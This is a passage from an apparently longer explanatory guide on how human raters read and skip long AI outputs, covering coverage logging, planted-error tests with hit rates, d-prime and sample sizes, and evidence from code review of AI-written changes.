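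Part of that gain may be an artifact, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all 695 pairs, including the ones on which they then tested the model. A random forest that used every feature reached 61%. The mouse data may also be unusually informative, because the instructions encouraged workers to point at what they were reading. Without that advice, the pointer might be a poor guide to how people read short responses, since they can do so without touching the mouse. This is less of a problem for long responses, which people have to scroll through.

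A model that predicts a rater's choice from reading time doesn't show that the choice was good. Workers tended to spend longer on the response they preferred and to read further into it, but someone who read only response A and voted for it would fit the same pattern. The more accurate the predictions, the more important it is for a client to find out whether raters kept reading a response because they liked it or chose it because they hadn't read the other one.

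Laboratory results from Lopez-Cardona and colleagues complicate the pattern, because participants spent slightly more time per word on rejected responses. However, the study used the original dataset's labels to classify responses as rejected, not its own participants' preferences. Weak responses may contain awkward or puzzling sentences, and people may slow down over these before giving up on the rest. Time per word and the amount of text read therefore need separate measurements.

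### Does skipping make the label worse?

In PreferRead, coverage had no visible relationship with agreement between raters. Average coverage was 0.58 for pairs who agreed and 0.57 for pairs who disagreed, a difference well within chance. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of annotations.

Duggan and Payne, in *Skim reading by satisficing*, analyzed the eye movements of people skimming explanatory text under time pressure. These readers directed their attention to the most important information and remembered the meaning better as a result. The paper proposes that people read until they are no longer learning much and then skip ahead. An earlier study, *Text Skimming*, found that skimmers spent more time near the tops of pages and the beginnings of paragraphs, which resembles what raters do. Skimming this way is a good policy for writing that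 puts the main point first.

Stopping early can be even more sensible when the task is only to choose, because the unread text matters only if it could reverse the choice. Reading on is worthwhile if

q × L > c

where q is the probability that the unread text would change the choice, L is the cost of a wrong label, and c is the cost of reading further. Suppose a rater has 300 words left. At 240 words a minute and the earlier target wage of 25 cents a minute, finishing them costs 31 cents. If the chance of a reversal is 5%, finishing is worthwhile when a wrong label costs more than $6.25. If the chance is 0.1%, a wrong label would have to cost more than $310.

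The client and the rater will put different values into this formula, because a wrong label may do the client a good deal of harm but doesn't affect the rater unless someone finds out. A rater paid per pair may therefore stop reading at a point that makes sense for them but is much too early for the client. Raters also have to guess q before seeing the rest of the text. In the leap-year example from the beginning, the correct explanation in response A gives the rater good reason to think the code below it is correct too.

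The argument also applies better to the rejected response than to the chosen one. Once a rater has found a fatal fault in B, the end of B hardly matters, but the end of A still does, because A could contain something worse. Sensible early stopping should therefore leave unread text mostly in the rejected response. PreferRead's raters did skip more there, but they also skipped an average of 15.6 words in the response they chose. Another possible explanation for the difference is that some raters rejected a response because they never reached its best part. PreferRead can't separate these explanations, because it did not control where in a response the deciding information appeared.

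Wilkinson, Reader and Payne studied learners who had limited time to divide among several online texts. Most commonly, the learners came to prefer certain texts through a form of satisficing, without explicitly comparing them. Choosing a text to study from is not the same as rating it, but a rater who works this way could settle on an acceptable response without weighing it against the other.

Agreeing and disagreeing raters had similar coverage, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Raters who read little because a pair is easy should agree, while those who read little because they are careless should often disagree. These two effects could cancel out in an average over all pairs. A better analysis would compare raters who read different amounts of the same pair, or at least of equally difficult pairs.

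If every rater skips the passage that contains an error, agreement between them can't reveal it. To find out whether skipping harms accuracy, researchers need responses with known faults, such as planted errors.

Other measures in PreferRead did differ with agreement. Raters who agreed were more likely to re-read something. Those who disagreed had slightly longer reading paths, took more time per word (338 milliseconds against 315), and switched between the responses more often. Difficult pairs probably cause both hesitation and disagreement. A client who treated long reading times as proof of quality would therefore favor the labels on which raters disagreed most.

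Close attention didn't always lead to an obviously good choice. In one PreferRead example, a user asked for interesting flavorings to mix into beef patties. One response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other digressed into the uses of mayonnaise, including its use as a weapon. De Langis and colleagues reproduce the record of one rater, who lingered on the line about the weapon and then chose that response as more helpful.

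### Logging coverage on a working project

Few clients will want to blur their rating screens or ask raters to turn on a webcam, but an ordinary web page can record which paragraphs are visible, how the rater scrolls and where the pointer is. In *Getting the Most from Eye-Tracking*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how well they could estimate reading time from such records alone. Nine people read email newsletters in a laboratory while an eye-tracker measured how long they actually spent reading each news item.

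The simplest method divides each second among the items on screen according to how much of the window they fill. Its estimates were off by 43% on average for items people read for ten seconds or more. Assigning the time to the item nearest the pointer was no better, with an error of 46%. A neural network trained on the eye-tracking data reduced the error to 27%. When the network classified an item as read, it was right 81% of the time, but it missed about a third of the items people had read. These results come from a small group reading newsletters, and a client who docked raters' pay on such evidence would punish many of them unfairly.

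Time on screen is more reliable for showing that a rater did not read a passage than that they did. Kong and colleagues counted anything faster than 400 words a minute as skipping. At that speed, 100 words take 15 seconds. If the last 100 words of response A, including the faulty leap-year function, were on screen for only four seconds, the rater can't have read them properly. If they were on screen for two minutes, the rater may have read them twice or been away from the screen. The method works best on long responses, where clients need it most, because raters have to scroll through them, while two short responses may stay on screen together throughout.

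A project could log how many seconds each paragraph was visible, divide the paragraph's length by that time, and count how often raters would have had to read impossibly fast. Totals across many raters would be more useful than judgments of individuals. If half the raters never display the final fifth of responses over 800 words, the task is too long for the pay or the screen, and the client can change it before collecting more labels. A small trial with blurred text could then check whether screen times roughly reflect how much raters read.

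Even this modest log is a form of workplace surveillance. De Langis and colleagues warn that mouse movements could identify a person, and they obtained consent and anonymized their data. Chang and colleagues recorded no video and anonymized worker IDs, but acknowledge that research like theirs could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent. A client can reduce the risk by calculating the seconds per paragraph in the rater's browser and never storing the pointer's path. Raters should know about the log before they accept the work, although consent means less when refusing means losing the job. If their pay depends on the numbers, some will learn to scroll to the bottom and wait instead of reading.

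## Testing whether raters miss more errors in longer text

Researchers can test whether skipping text makes raters' judgments worse by inserting known mistakes, called planted errors, into outputs. If raters find the same mistake less often when the surrounding text is longer, length is harming their judgment.

### Building the test

The faulty response in the leap-year example could serve as one item in this test. A researcher would correct the function to make a clean version, then write both versions at 200, 600 and 1,200 words. The longer texts would add accurate material about the history of the calendar. In each version, the function and the sentence about century years that exposes the bug would be the same at every length. Otherwise raters might miss the error in the long text only because the error was harder to spot.

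The researcher also has to control the error's position. If all the extra material came before the function, the longest text would also have the latest error, and either could explain a drop in detection. Putting the function near the beginning, the middle and the end at each length separates the two effects, but it requires nine faulty versions and nine clean ones. Each rater should see only one of the eighteen, because anyone who has found the bug once will look for it again. A full test needs many such items with different errors.

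Raters should say where the error is and what is wrong. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, had students write down the numbers of the two sentences that contradicted each other and explain the contradiction. Without this kind of rule, a rater who objects to a correct sentence gets credit for finding the error.

Errors that almost everyone misses are little use for measuring the effect of length, because detection can hardly fall further. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people checked AI recommendations about everyday decisions, such as which earbuds to buy. Six noticed a recommendation that broke one of the user's stated requirements, but only one noticed a statement that contradicted the linked source. The main experiment therefore used only broken requirements.

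The instructions depend on what the client wants to know. If raters are told to search for errors, the test measures how well they can find them. To learn how well raters normally find errors, a client should keep the usual instructions, pay and screen, and not mention errors.

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that artificial mistakes can't be used to measure detection in realistic settings, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that they can make detection look better than it is. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by starting with a real model error and correcting it to make the clean version. The proportion of faulty texts is harder to make realistic. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of how people check AI answers, 30% of the answers were wrong on average.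 People may search harder when one text in three contains an error than when one in fifty does.

### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

The hit rate is the share of faulty texts in which raters report the planted error. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean texts in which they report an error that isn't there. A test needs both, because a rater who objects to everything has a hit rate of 100%. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers, the best of which caught 71. He did not measure false positives, so the best reviewer may have been better at detecting errors than the others or may just have reported more problems.

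Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d-prime:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. If raters report errors equally often in faulty and clean texts, d′ is 0, and they can't tell the two apart.

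Suppose Maya and Tom each judge 100 faulty texts and 100 clean ones. Maya finds 60 of the errors and raises 10 false alarms, so her d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. Tom finds 80 errors but raises 30 false alarms, so his d′ is 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.4. Tom is slightly worse at telling faulty texts from clean ones. He catches more errors only because he needs less evidence before he objects, which psychologists call a lower criterion.

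A change in how readily raters reject answers can easily be mistaken for a change in their ability to spot errors. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that 14 AI models rejected fewer wrong answers when the answers came with plausible explanations, but their rejection rate for correct answers also fell, by about 11 percentage points. Their criterion for rejecting an answer had shifted, with no clear average change in their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Anyone who looked only at the correct answers would have concluded that explanations helped. A long, detailed response might likewise make human raters more reluctant to object without making them worse at seeing errors.

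### Coverage times recognition

A simple model links detection to reading:

P(rater detects the error) = P(rater reads the passage) × P(rater recognizes the error, having read it)

In the invented figures below, only the chance that raters read the faulty passage changes with text length. Raters who read it recognize the error 75% of the time, and raters raise false alarms on 10% of clean texts.

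| Length of text | Chance of reading the passage | Chance of recognizing the error | Hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 95% | 75% | 71% | 1.8 |
| 600 words | 80% | 75% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 1,200 words | 60% | 75% | 45% | 1.2 |

Detection falls by more than a third although the raters are just as good at recognizing the error as before. Sensitivity (d′) falls too, so it can't be used to tell whether a rater skipped the passage or read it and didn't understand it. *Counting the Bandages* describes an extreme case, in which an AI model reviewed briefs containing wrong figures. The model corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the mistake (20 out of 20), and all 16 mistakes it let through came from reviews in which it never looked at such a line. Detection in that experiment depended entirely on coverage, but human raters probably also miss some errors in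 passages they have read.

To separate the two factors, a researcher can show some raters only the faulty passage and any context needed to recognize the error. If 75% of them find it there and 45% find it in the full text, the model implies that 60% of raters read the passage in the full text. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) made a similar comparison by giving AI models either a whole scientific paper or just the page with the error. On 36 errors, OpenAI's o3 found 8.5 percentage points more when it saw only the page. Qwen 2.5-VL, a weaker model, did no better with the single page, so length was not its main difficulty. The researchers left out equations and proofs, which often rely on notation defined many pages earlier. Code can also depend on distant text, as when a function calls another function elsewhere in the response.

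The calculation assumes that length affects only coverage, but it may also affect recognition. A rater who reads every word of a long text has more to keep in mind when they reach the faulty sentence. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding. This is only a correlation, since more confused students may get longer replies. If length impairs recognition, the calculation will underestimate how many raters read the passage.

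### How many judgments a test needs

Small tests can miss a large effect. Suppose a client wants to know whether detection falls from 60% in 600-word texts to 45% in 1,200-word texts, as in the table. The usual formula for the number of judgments per group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p̄ is their average. Here it gives 173 judgments of faulty texts at each length. With that many, a real fall of this size would produce a statistically significant result (at the 5% level) four times out of five, which statisticians call 80% power. The clean texts are extra.

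The formula treats every judgment as independent, as if 173 different people each judged one text. Judgments by the same rater resemble each other, so each adds less information. If each rater judges ten faulty texts at one length and the correlation between a rater's judgments is 0.1, the client needs 1 + (9 × 0.1) = 1.9 times as many judgments, or about 330 per group. Having each rater judge texts of both lengths can reduce that number, because the client can then compare the same rater's judgments of long and short texts. The client also needs many different errors, however many raters there are, because 330 judgments of the same three bugs only show how often raters miss those three.

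Pairwise preferences make the effect harder to detect. Suppose raters compare a faulty response with a clean one of otherwise equal quality. Those who detect the error choose the clean response, and the others choose at random. If 60% of raters detect the error, 80% choose correctly; if 45% detect it, 72.5% do. This reduces the gap from 15 points to 7.5, so the client needs about 505 judgments per group to detect it. Because a substantial decline in error detection can go unnoticed in an ordinary preference dataset, it is better to ask raters directly whether they found anything wrong.

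### What the experiments found

The cleanest test of length is more than forty years old and did not involve AI. Glenberg and colleagues gave 94 psychology students short expository texts on medieval plague, inflation and political media. Half the students read one-paragraph texts. The other half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones, which lengthened the published example from about 70 words to about 210. Each student read one consistent text and two that ended in a pair of contradictory sentences. The students were told to look for possible contradictions and could take as long as they liked.

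The students found the contradiction 79% of the time in one-paragraph texts and 51% of the time in three-paragraph texts. In the clean texts, they wrongly objected to the last two sentences 15% of the time when the text was short and 19% when it was long. These rates give a d′ of about 1.8 for the short texts and 0.9 for the long ones. The students who read more were worse at telling a contradiction from a sound conclusion, rather than more reluctant to object, even though the two sentences they had to compare were next to each other.

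Glenberg and colleagues suggested that readers try to connect each new sentence to something they have already read, and that a longer text gives them more places to connect it, so fewer readers compare it with the sentence just before. They thought this, rather than skipping, explained the result. If they are right, students given longer texts still read the contradictory sentences but were less likely to notice the contradiction. They also checked whether a few careless students could account for the result, and found that the failures were spread across students about as evenly as chance would produce. In 37% of cases with three-paragraph texts, a student missed the contradiction and still claimed a good understanding of the text, compared with 11% for one paragraph. Since the experiment covered only three topics and the contradiction always came at the end, the size of the drop in detection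 may not carry over to other material.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length by asking 24 people, mostly professionals in fields such as finance and healthcare, to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 questions adapted from a well-known test of critical thinking. Each answer worked through an argument step by step and ended with a yes or no. In seven answers, the researchers planted an error in the conclusion but left the reasoning unchanged. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers afterwards sorted them into short, medium and long thirds.

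| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers correctly judged wrong (hits) | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| 95% confidence interval | 13–42% | 36–71% | 17–49% |
| Correct answers judged wrong (false alarms) | 29% | 19% | 21% |
| d′ calculated from these rates | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Participants did best on medium-length answers, as Friedman and colleagues had predicted. They did worst on the shortest answers, where they objected to correct conclusions slightly more often than to wrong ones.

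This result is too weak to justify a word limit. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the true rates for medium and long answers could be the same. GPT-5 also wrote longer answers to some questions than to others, and with only seven faulty answers across the three length groups, a single easy question could have produced the peak in the middle. The statistical model allows for differences between questions, but it can't do so reliably with so few of them. Friedman and colleagues recommend a follow-up study that fixes the answer lengths and keeps the information the same at each length.

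"Long" in this experiment also means 150 words at most, which takes less than 40 seconds to read. Participants had little reason to skip part of an answer that short, and the error was easy to find because it was always in the last line. Some participants wrote that the reasoning looked fine but the conclusion suddenly switched. Many others seem to have trusted the model's conclusion. The experiment is therefore better evidence of deference to a confident answer than of incomplete reading.

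Length can also make raters see errors that don't exist. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), 124 crowdworkers compared one-line hotel highlights, written by a language model, with the hotel descriptions they were based on and marked any unsupported words. Each worker judged eight real examples and two attention checks. One check praised a hotel near Dubai's Mall of the Emirates for its views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Only 24% of the workers passed the checks, even though passing raised their pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour.

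Many workers marked too much text as wrong. Specialists reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32, and the problem was worse for hotels with long descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description assumed the model had made it up. The instructions had encouraged them to search the page with Ctrl+F. This is plausibly satisficing, but the study didn't test that explanation. Two workers' marks overlapped little for both short and long descriptions, though slightly more for long ones (0.34 against 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match). The higher overlap could arise if both workers gave up looking for the same hard-to-find fact.

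The long text in that study was the source, and the output was a single sentence. A test of long outputs should measure the effects of source length and output length separately, because they may change the number of reported errors in opposite directions. Raters who skip part of the output miss the errors in it, but if they skip part of the source, they may report a false error because they didn't read the evidence for a claim. A client who only counts reported errors might therefore see no change as texts get longer, even if the reports become much less accurate.

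*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) shows how far ordinary error-marking can fall short. The researchers had crowdworkers check responses from models of that period for factual and other errors, then carefully checked a subset themselves. They also instructed the models to write either assertively or cautiously.

| Style of response | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
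|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many faulty responses as the researchers did when responses were written in the normal style, and less than a tenth as many when the style was assertive. These ratios don't measure the share of faulty responses that workers caught, because the two groups may have objected to different responses and the only standard is the researchers' own judgment. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of tone. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims, so workers had less to check in addition to reading less confident prose.

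Time pressure probably contributed. The workers were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they received 60 pence for each pair of responses and their median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In an earlier part of the study, workers recognized a response to the wrong prompt more than 97% of the time, but that check only detects people who aren't reading at all and would miss those who read the response without looking anything up.

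### Outputs longer than 500 words

No published experiment appears to have planted errors in model outputs longer than 500 words, varied the length independently of the content, and measured how many errors human raters found. The claim that raters miss more errors in long outputs is therefore an inference from reading behavior and shorter texts.

The nearest case is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tested ways to make people think harder about AI-assisted office work. In one task, participants saw a 521-word AI draft summarizing product reviews, but the researchers had planted the error in the AI's plan for the task and didn't vary the draft's length. Zheng and colleagues didn't vary length either. They planted errors in responses of several paragraphs, had 180 people act on them, and mainly found that people spent less time on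 a response, and accepted more faulty ones unchanged, if the assistant had first asked them clarifying questions. About four-fifths of these people said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI, which suggests that asking raters how carefully they read is a poor substitute for testing them.

Experts can miss most errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether the draft stated something false or left out something important. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Replies to patients are usually fairly short, so incomplete reading may not be the main cause of the missed errors.

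Glenberg and colleagues tried a text of 1,600 words in unpublished preliminary studies. In one, every reader missed a contradiction near the end, and 95% were confident that they had understood the passage. But to notice the contradiction, readers had to infer something from earlier parts of the text, so it may have been too hard to find at any length. The study did not include a shorter version for comparison.

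Finding and verifying natural errors in long outputs takes a lot of time, which may partly explain the gap. Kamoi and colleagues report that 14 experts spent 90 hours annotating 900 model responses, or six minutes each, although the responses averaged no more than about 170 tokens (roughly 125 words). The researchers avoided tasks with very long contexts because these were too hard for annotators. Planting errors avoids most of this work because the researcher already knows where the mistake is and only has to check that the rest of the text is correct.

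Paying raters to read for such an experiment would be cheap. At 240 words a minute and $15 an hour, 173 judgments of 300-word texts and 173 of 1,200-word texts would cost about $270. Adding the same number of clean texts doubles that, and allowing for ten judgments from each rater brings it to about $1,000. Preparing the texts and paying raters for the time they spend writing answers would cost extra. A client about to spend $500,000 on preference data could first run the test on its own raters and its own kind of output.

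## Checking code and reasoning traces

Skipping text matters more when annotators judge code or reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that many models write out before answering, than when they judge ordinary prose. One wrong condition in a leap-year function may cause date errors in every program that relies on it, whereas a reader can still use the rest of a calendar history if one paragraph is wrong.

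Longer reasoning traces are more likely to contain an error. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 50 steps of a trace will be right only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). When the first ten steps are correct and a rater accepts the other forty without checking them, the rater will miss at least one error about a third of the time.

Steps also depend on earlier steps. Line 40 of a program may use a value set on line 6, so a rater who jumps to line 40 has to remember that value or go back for it. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which programmers with more working memory were better at finding defects spread across several parts of the code, though working memory was only weakly linked to finding other defects.

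A rater can check code and reasoning traces in ways that don't work for most prose. The rater can run code without reading it, or compare a trace's final answer with a known solution without reading the steps.

### Missing steps and agreeable verdicts

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025, since revised) reports the most direct test of how well people spot faulty reasoning. Each of 800 American workers on Mechanical Turk saw one item: a picture and short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable. Some reasoning chains had no errors. In the others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, made one step contradict another, or added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated how much they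 agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

Half the verdicts matched the label in the benchmark that the situations came from, and the other half contradicted it. The table shows the share of participants who reported an error.

| Reasoning chain | All verdicts | d′ calculated from these rates | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (false alarms) | 15.5% | | 4% | 27% |
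| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.7 | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 | 51% | 78% |

Missing steps were by far the hardest errors to notice. To find one, the reader has to work out what the argument needs, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. Omissions were the most common error when Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six AI models, so raters are likely to encounter them more often than any other error.

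Participants who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error, though the correlation was modest (−0.29). The last two columns are stronger evidence because the researchers chose the verdicts. A wrong verdict led people to report more errors of every kind, including errors in clean chains. For contradictions, d′ was about 1.9 with a right verdict and 1.5 with a wrong one, so a wrong verdict made people readier to object but no better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. Some of those false alarms may be fair criticism, since it can be reasonable to object to a clean chain that reaches a wrong verdict.

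Tone had a smaller effect. Participants reported errors in 50% of chains with hedged wording, 47% with neutral wording and 41% with confident wording. These figures average 46%, compared with 58% for flawed chains alone, so they seem to include the clean chains. Confident wording may therefore have made participants less willing to report any error, real or not.

Haste is unlikely to be the only cause of the missed errors. The median participant took 6.8 minutes, and the researchers excluded anyone who finished in less than one minute. They also state that detection rates stayed stable when they left out fast responses, but they don't give the figures. A slow participant may still have skipped the reasoning. The study also can't show whether participants miss more errors in longer traces, because Park and colleagues neither varied nor reported trace length.

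### Size and missed defects in code review

Much more evidence exists on code review, in which programmers read a colleague's changes before adding them to a shared program. On sites such as GitHub, the author submits the changes as a pull request, and reviewers comment on particular lines. Reviewers often know the program and may have to deal with its bugs later, so they are probably more able and motivated than most paid raters.

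Fregnan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which 106 participants, mostly software developers, reviewed five short Java files totaling fewer than 300 lines. The participants didn't know that two files contained planted bugs. One bug resembled the leap-year error: according to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code gave level 2 no discount. When that file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The other bug was a missing command that let the program run on into the wrong case. 52% of participants found it when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

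Everyone in the experiment reviewed the same amount of code, so it shows an effect of position, not of length. The effect was clear for only one of the two bugs, and the odds of finding that bug were 64% lower in the last file. Later citations can misstate this result. For example, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected.

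Advice on the size of code changes often goes back to a 2006 study at Cisco, where 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews over ten months. They used a tool made by Jason Cohen's company, and Cohen described the project in an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. In *Modern Code Review*, Duerschmid still teaches a "400-line rule" that reviewers become much less effective once a change exceeds 200 to 400 lines. An article on the trade site CM Crossroads bases the limit on the defects reviewers found per line, which fell as changes grew.

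The study measured defects found per line, but it could not establish what share of defects reviewers missed without knowing how many the code contained. Large changes may include long stretches of simple or copied code with few defects. The study's advice on speed has the same problem. According to a summary by the developer Conley, reviewers who covered more than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases, but people also read faster when code is easy and has few defects.

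The speeds are still useful for budgeting. At 400 lines an hour, reading 100 lines of code takes 15 minutes and costs $3.75 at the hourly rate of $15 used in the earlier reading budget. Reading a pair of 100-line programs would cost $7.50, so a client who pays $1 per pair is paying for about an eighth of the reading.

### The Mozilla figure

The best-known statistic on missed defects comes from *Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015), which studied 28,127 reviews of changes made in 2013 to code at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In 54% of the reviews, reviewers missed bugs in the changes they approved. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) repeats this figure as evidence of a significant gap in detection.

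The researchers identified missed bugs with an algorithm called SZZ rather than by rereading the changes. SZZ starts from a bug fix, finds the lines that the fix removed or replaced, and traces them to the change that last touched them. If that earlier change had passed review, the review counted as having missed a bug. Mozilla's tracking system did not distinguish bugs from feature requests, so the researchers treated every change as a bug fix. A correct line that someone later rewrote to add a feature could therefore count as a missed bug. In a manual check of the algorithm's results, 9% of the lines it had linked to bugs were only formatting, comments or blank lines.

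The 54% is the share of reviews that approved a change later linked to a fix, at one organization in one year. Earlier studies of older Mozilla data put the share of such changes at 30% and 42%. To measure the share of bugs that reviewers miss, the researchers would also have needed to count the bugs that reviewers caught, even if the algorithm had been perfect.

Kononenko and colleagues also found that larger changes, and changes to more files, were more likely to lead to later fixes. This pattern could arise even if reviewers read every line with the same care, so it doesn't establish that they pay less attention to large changes. Suppose every line has a 0.1% chance of containing a bug that the reviewer misses, in a change of any length. A 34-line change, the median size at Mozilla, then has a 3% chance of containing a missed bug. For a 650-line change, about the largest in the study,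 the chance is 48%.

Rahman and colleagues looked for signs of attention more directly, in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Each additional file in a request lowered the odds that a given file received a comment by 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. Reviewers seem to comment on a smaller share of the files in larger changes, though a reviewer may read a file, find nothing wrong and leave no comment.

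In the same study, Rahman and colleagues checked whether the next change to each file was a bug fix. It was for more than 60% of files in requests that changed two or three files, 35% in requests that changed ten, and more than 59% in requests that changed over twenty. These results give little support to the idea that small changes are safest. However, the rates are poor estimates of how often reviewers miss bugs, because the researchers identified bug fixes from words such as "fix" or "error" in the developers' notes and left out files that nobody changed again. The differences may also reflect the kind of work that small and large requests contain.

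Evidence that mixed changes hide defects is even weaker. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare reviews of the same unrelated edits when submitted as one change and when submitted separately. The Mozilla study's count of files is a poor substitute, because a single feature can require changes to many files.

### Reviewing AI-written changes in 2026

Developers report that AI has made code review harder. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company in July and August 2026 and interviewed another 24.

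| Experience during review | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI-assisted coding | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |

Only about 240 to 320 people answered each before-and-after question. The survey's response rate was 9%, so developers with complaints may be overrepresented. The answers also describe reviewers' impressions, which can't include the bugs they failed to notice. Some reviewers may feel less thorough because they have changed what they look for. In total, 71% said that their reviews had shifted toward higher-level matters such as design and intent.

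Reviewers' beliefs about their own attention can also conflict. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 1,355 developers, in which 64% worried that the default order of files might cause them to miss bugs. But in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, about three-quarters of participants said the position of the bugs had not affected their results.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in public GitHub projects, the share of accepted agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written code. However, for 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Agent-written code appears to get more independent review than human-written code if those developers count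 as independent reviewers, and less if they don't.

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 33,707 agent-written pull requests and found that 28% were merged within a minute. Their median size was 68 changed lines, which would take about ten minutes to read at 400 lines an hour. Many of these can't have been reviewed properly after submission, though the developer may have read the code beforehand. Larger requests received more reviews and comments in total, but neither this study nor the one by Agarwal and colleagues measured how many defects reviewers caught.

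### Running, checking and sampling

A rater who can't read every line can still do better than skimming from the top. Raters can run code, and a test takes about the same effort whether the function is 10 lines long or 200, but choosing the inputs is difficult. A rater could try the faulty leap-year function on fifty recent years and find nothing wrong, and only someone who knows the rule for century years is likely to try 1900. The code with the discount bug in Fregnan's experiment would pass tests for levels 3 and 5 and fail only at level 2. Raters should test the boundaries that the request or documentation mentions, such as the first and last level that qualifies for a discount.

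Tests also miss faults that don't change what the program does. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 defects from industrial and student reviews and found that 75% did not affect visible functionality but made the code harder to understand or modify. The figure covers only defects that reviewers found, so it isn't the share of all defects that tests would miss. A rater who must score the clarity of the code, as Nvidia's guidelines require, has to read at least some of it. Reading may also reveal a security hole that ordinary inputs never trigger.

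For a reasoning trace, the equivalent shortcut is to check the final answer first. A rater can tell from a wrong answer that something went wrong without reading the steps, but a right answer can come from faulty reasoning. Suppose a user asks how many leap years there were from 1901 to 2000, and the trace reasons that every fourth year is a leap year, so there were 25. The answer is right because 2000 was a leap year, but the same reasoning gives 25 for 1801 to 1900, when there were 24. The results from Park and colleagues suggest a further risk, since people reported fewer errors in reasoning that led to a right verdict. If the client wants a judgment of the reasoning, raters should judge the steps before they learn whether the answer is correct.

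Sampling steps at random avoids the habit of reading only the beginning. If a trace has n steps, m of them wrong, and the rater checks k, then

P(the sample contains a wrong step) = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps from n. With 40 steps and 10 checked, the chance of including a wrong step is 25% if there is only one and 70% if there are four. Sampling therefore works well for finding a model that makes frequent mistakes and badly for finding the single slip that ruins a proof. The rater must also look back at whatever each sampled step depends on, which reduces the saving.

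A rater who already knows that the answer is wrong can find the error more efficiently by halving the trace. The rater works out the correct intermediate result at the midpoint and compares it with the trace. If they match, the first lasting error is probably in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this on the remaining half narrows 32 steps down to one in five checks. The method needs intermediate results to check, and it can miss an early mistake that a later one cancels out.

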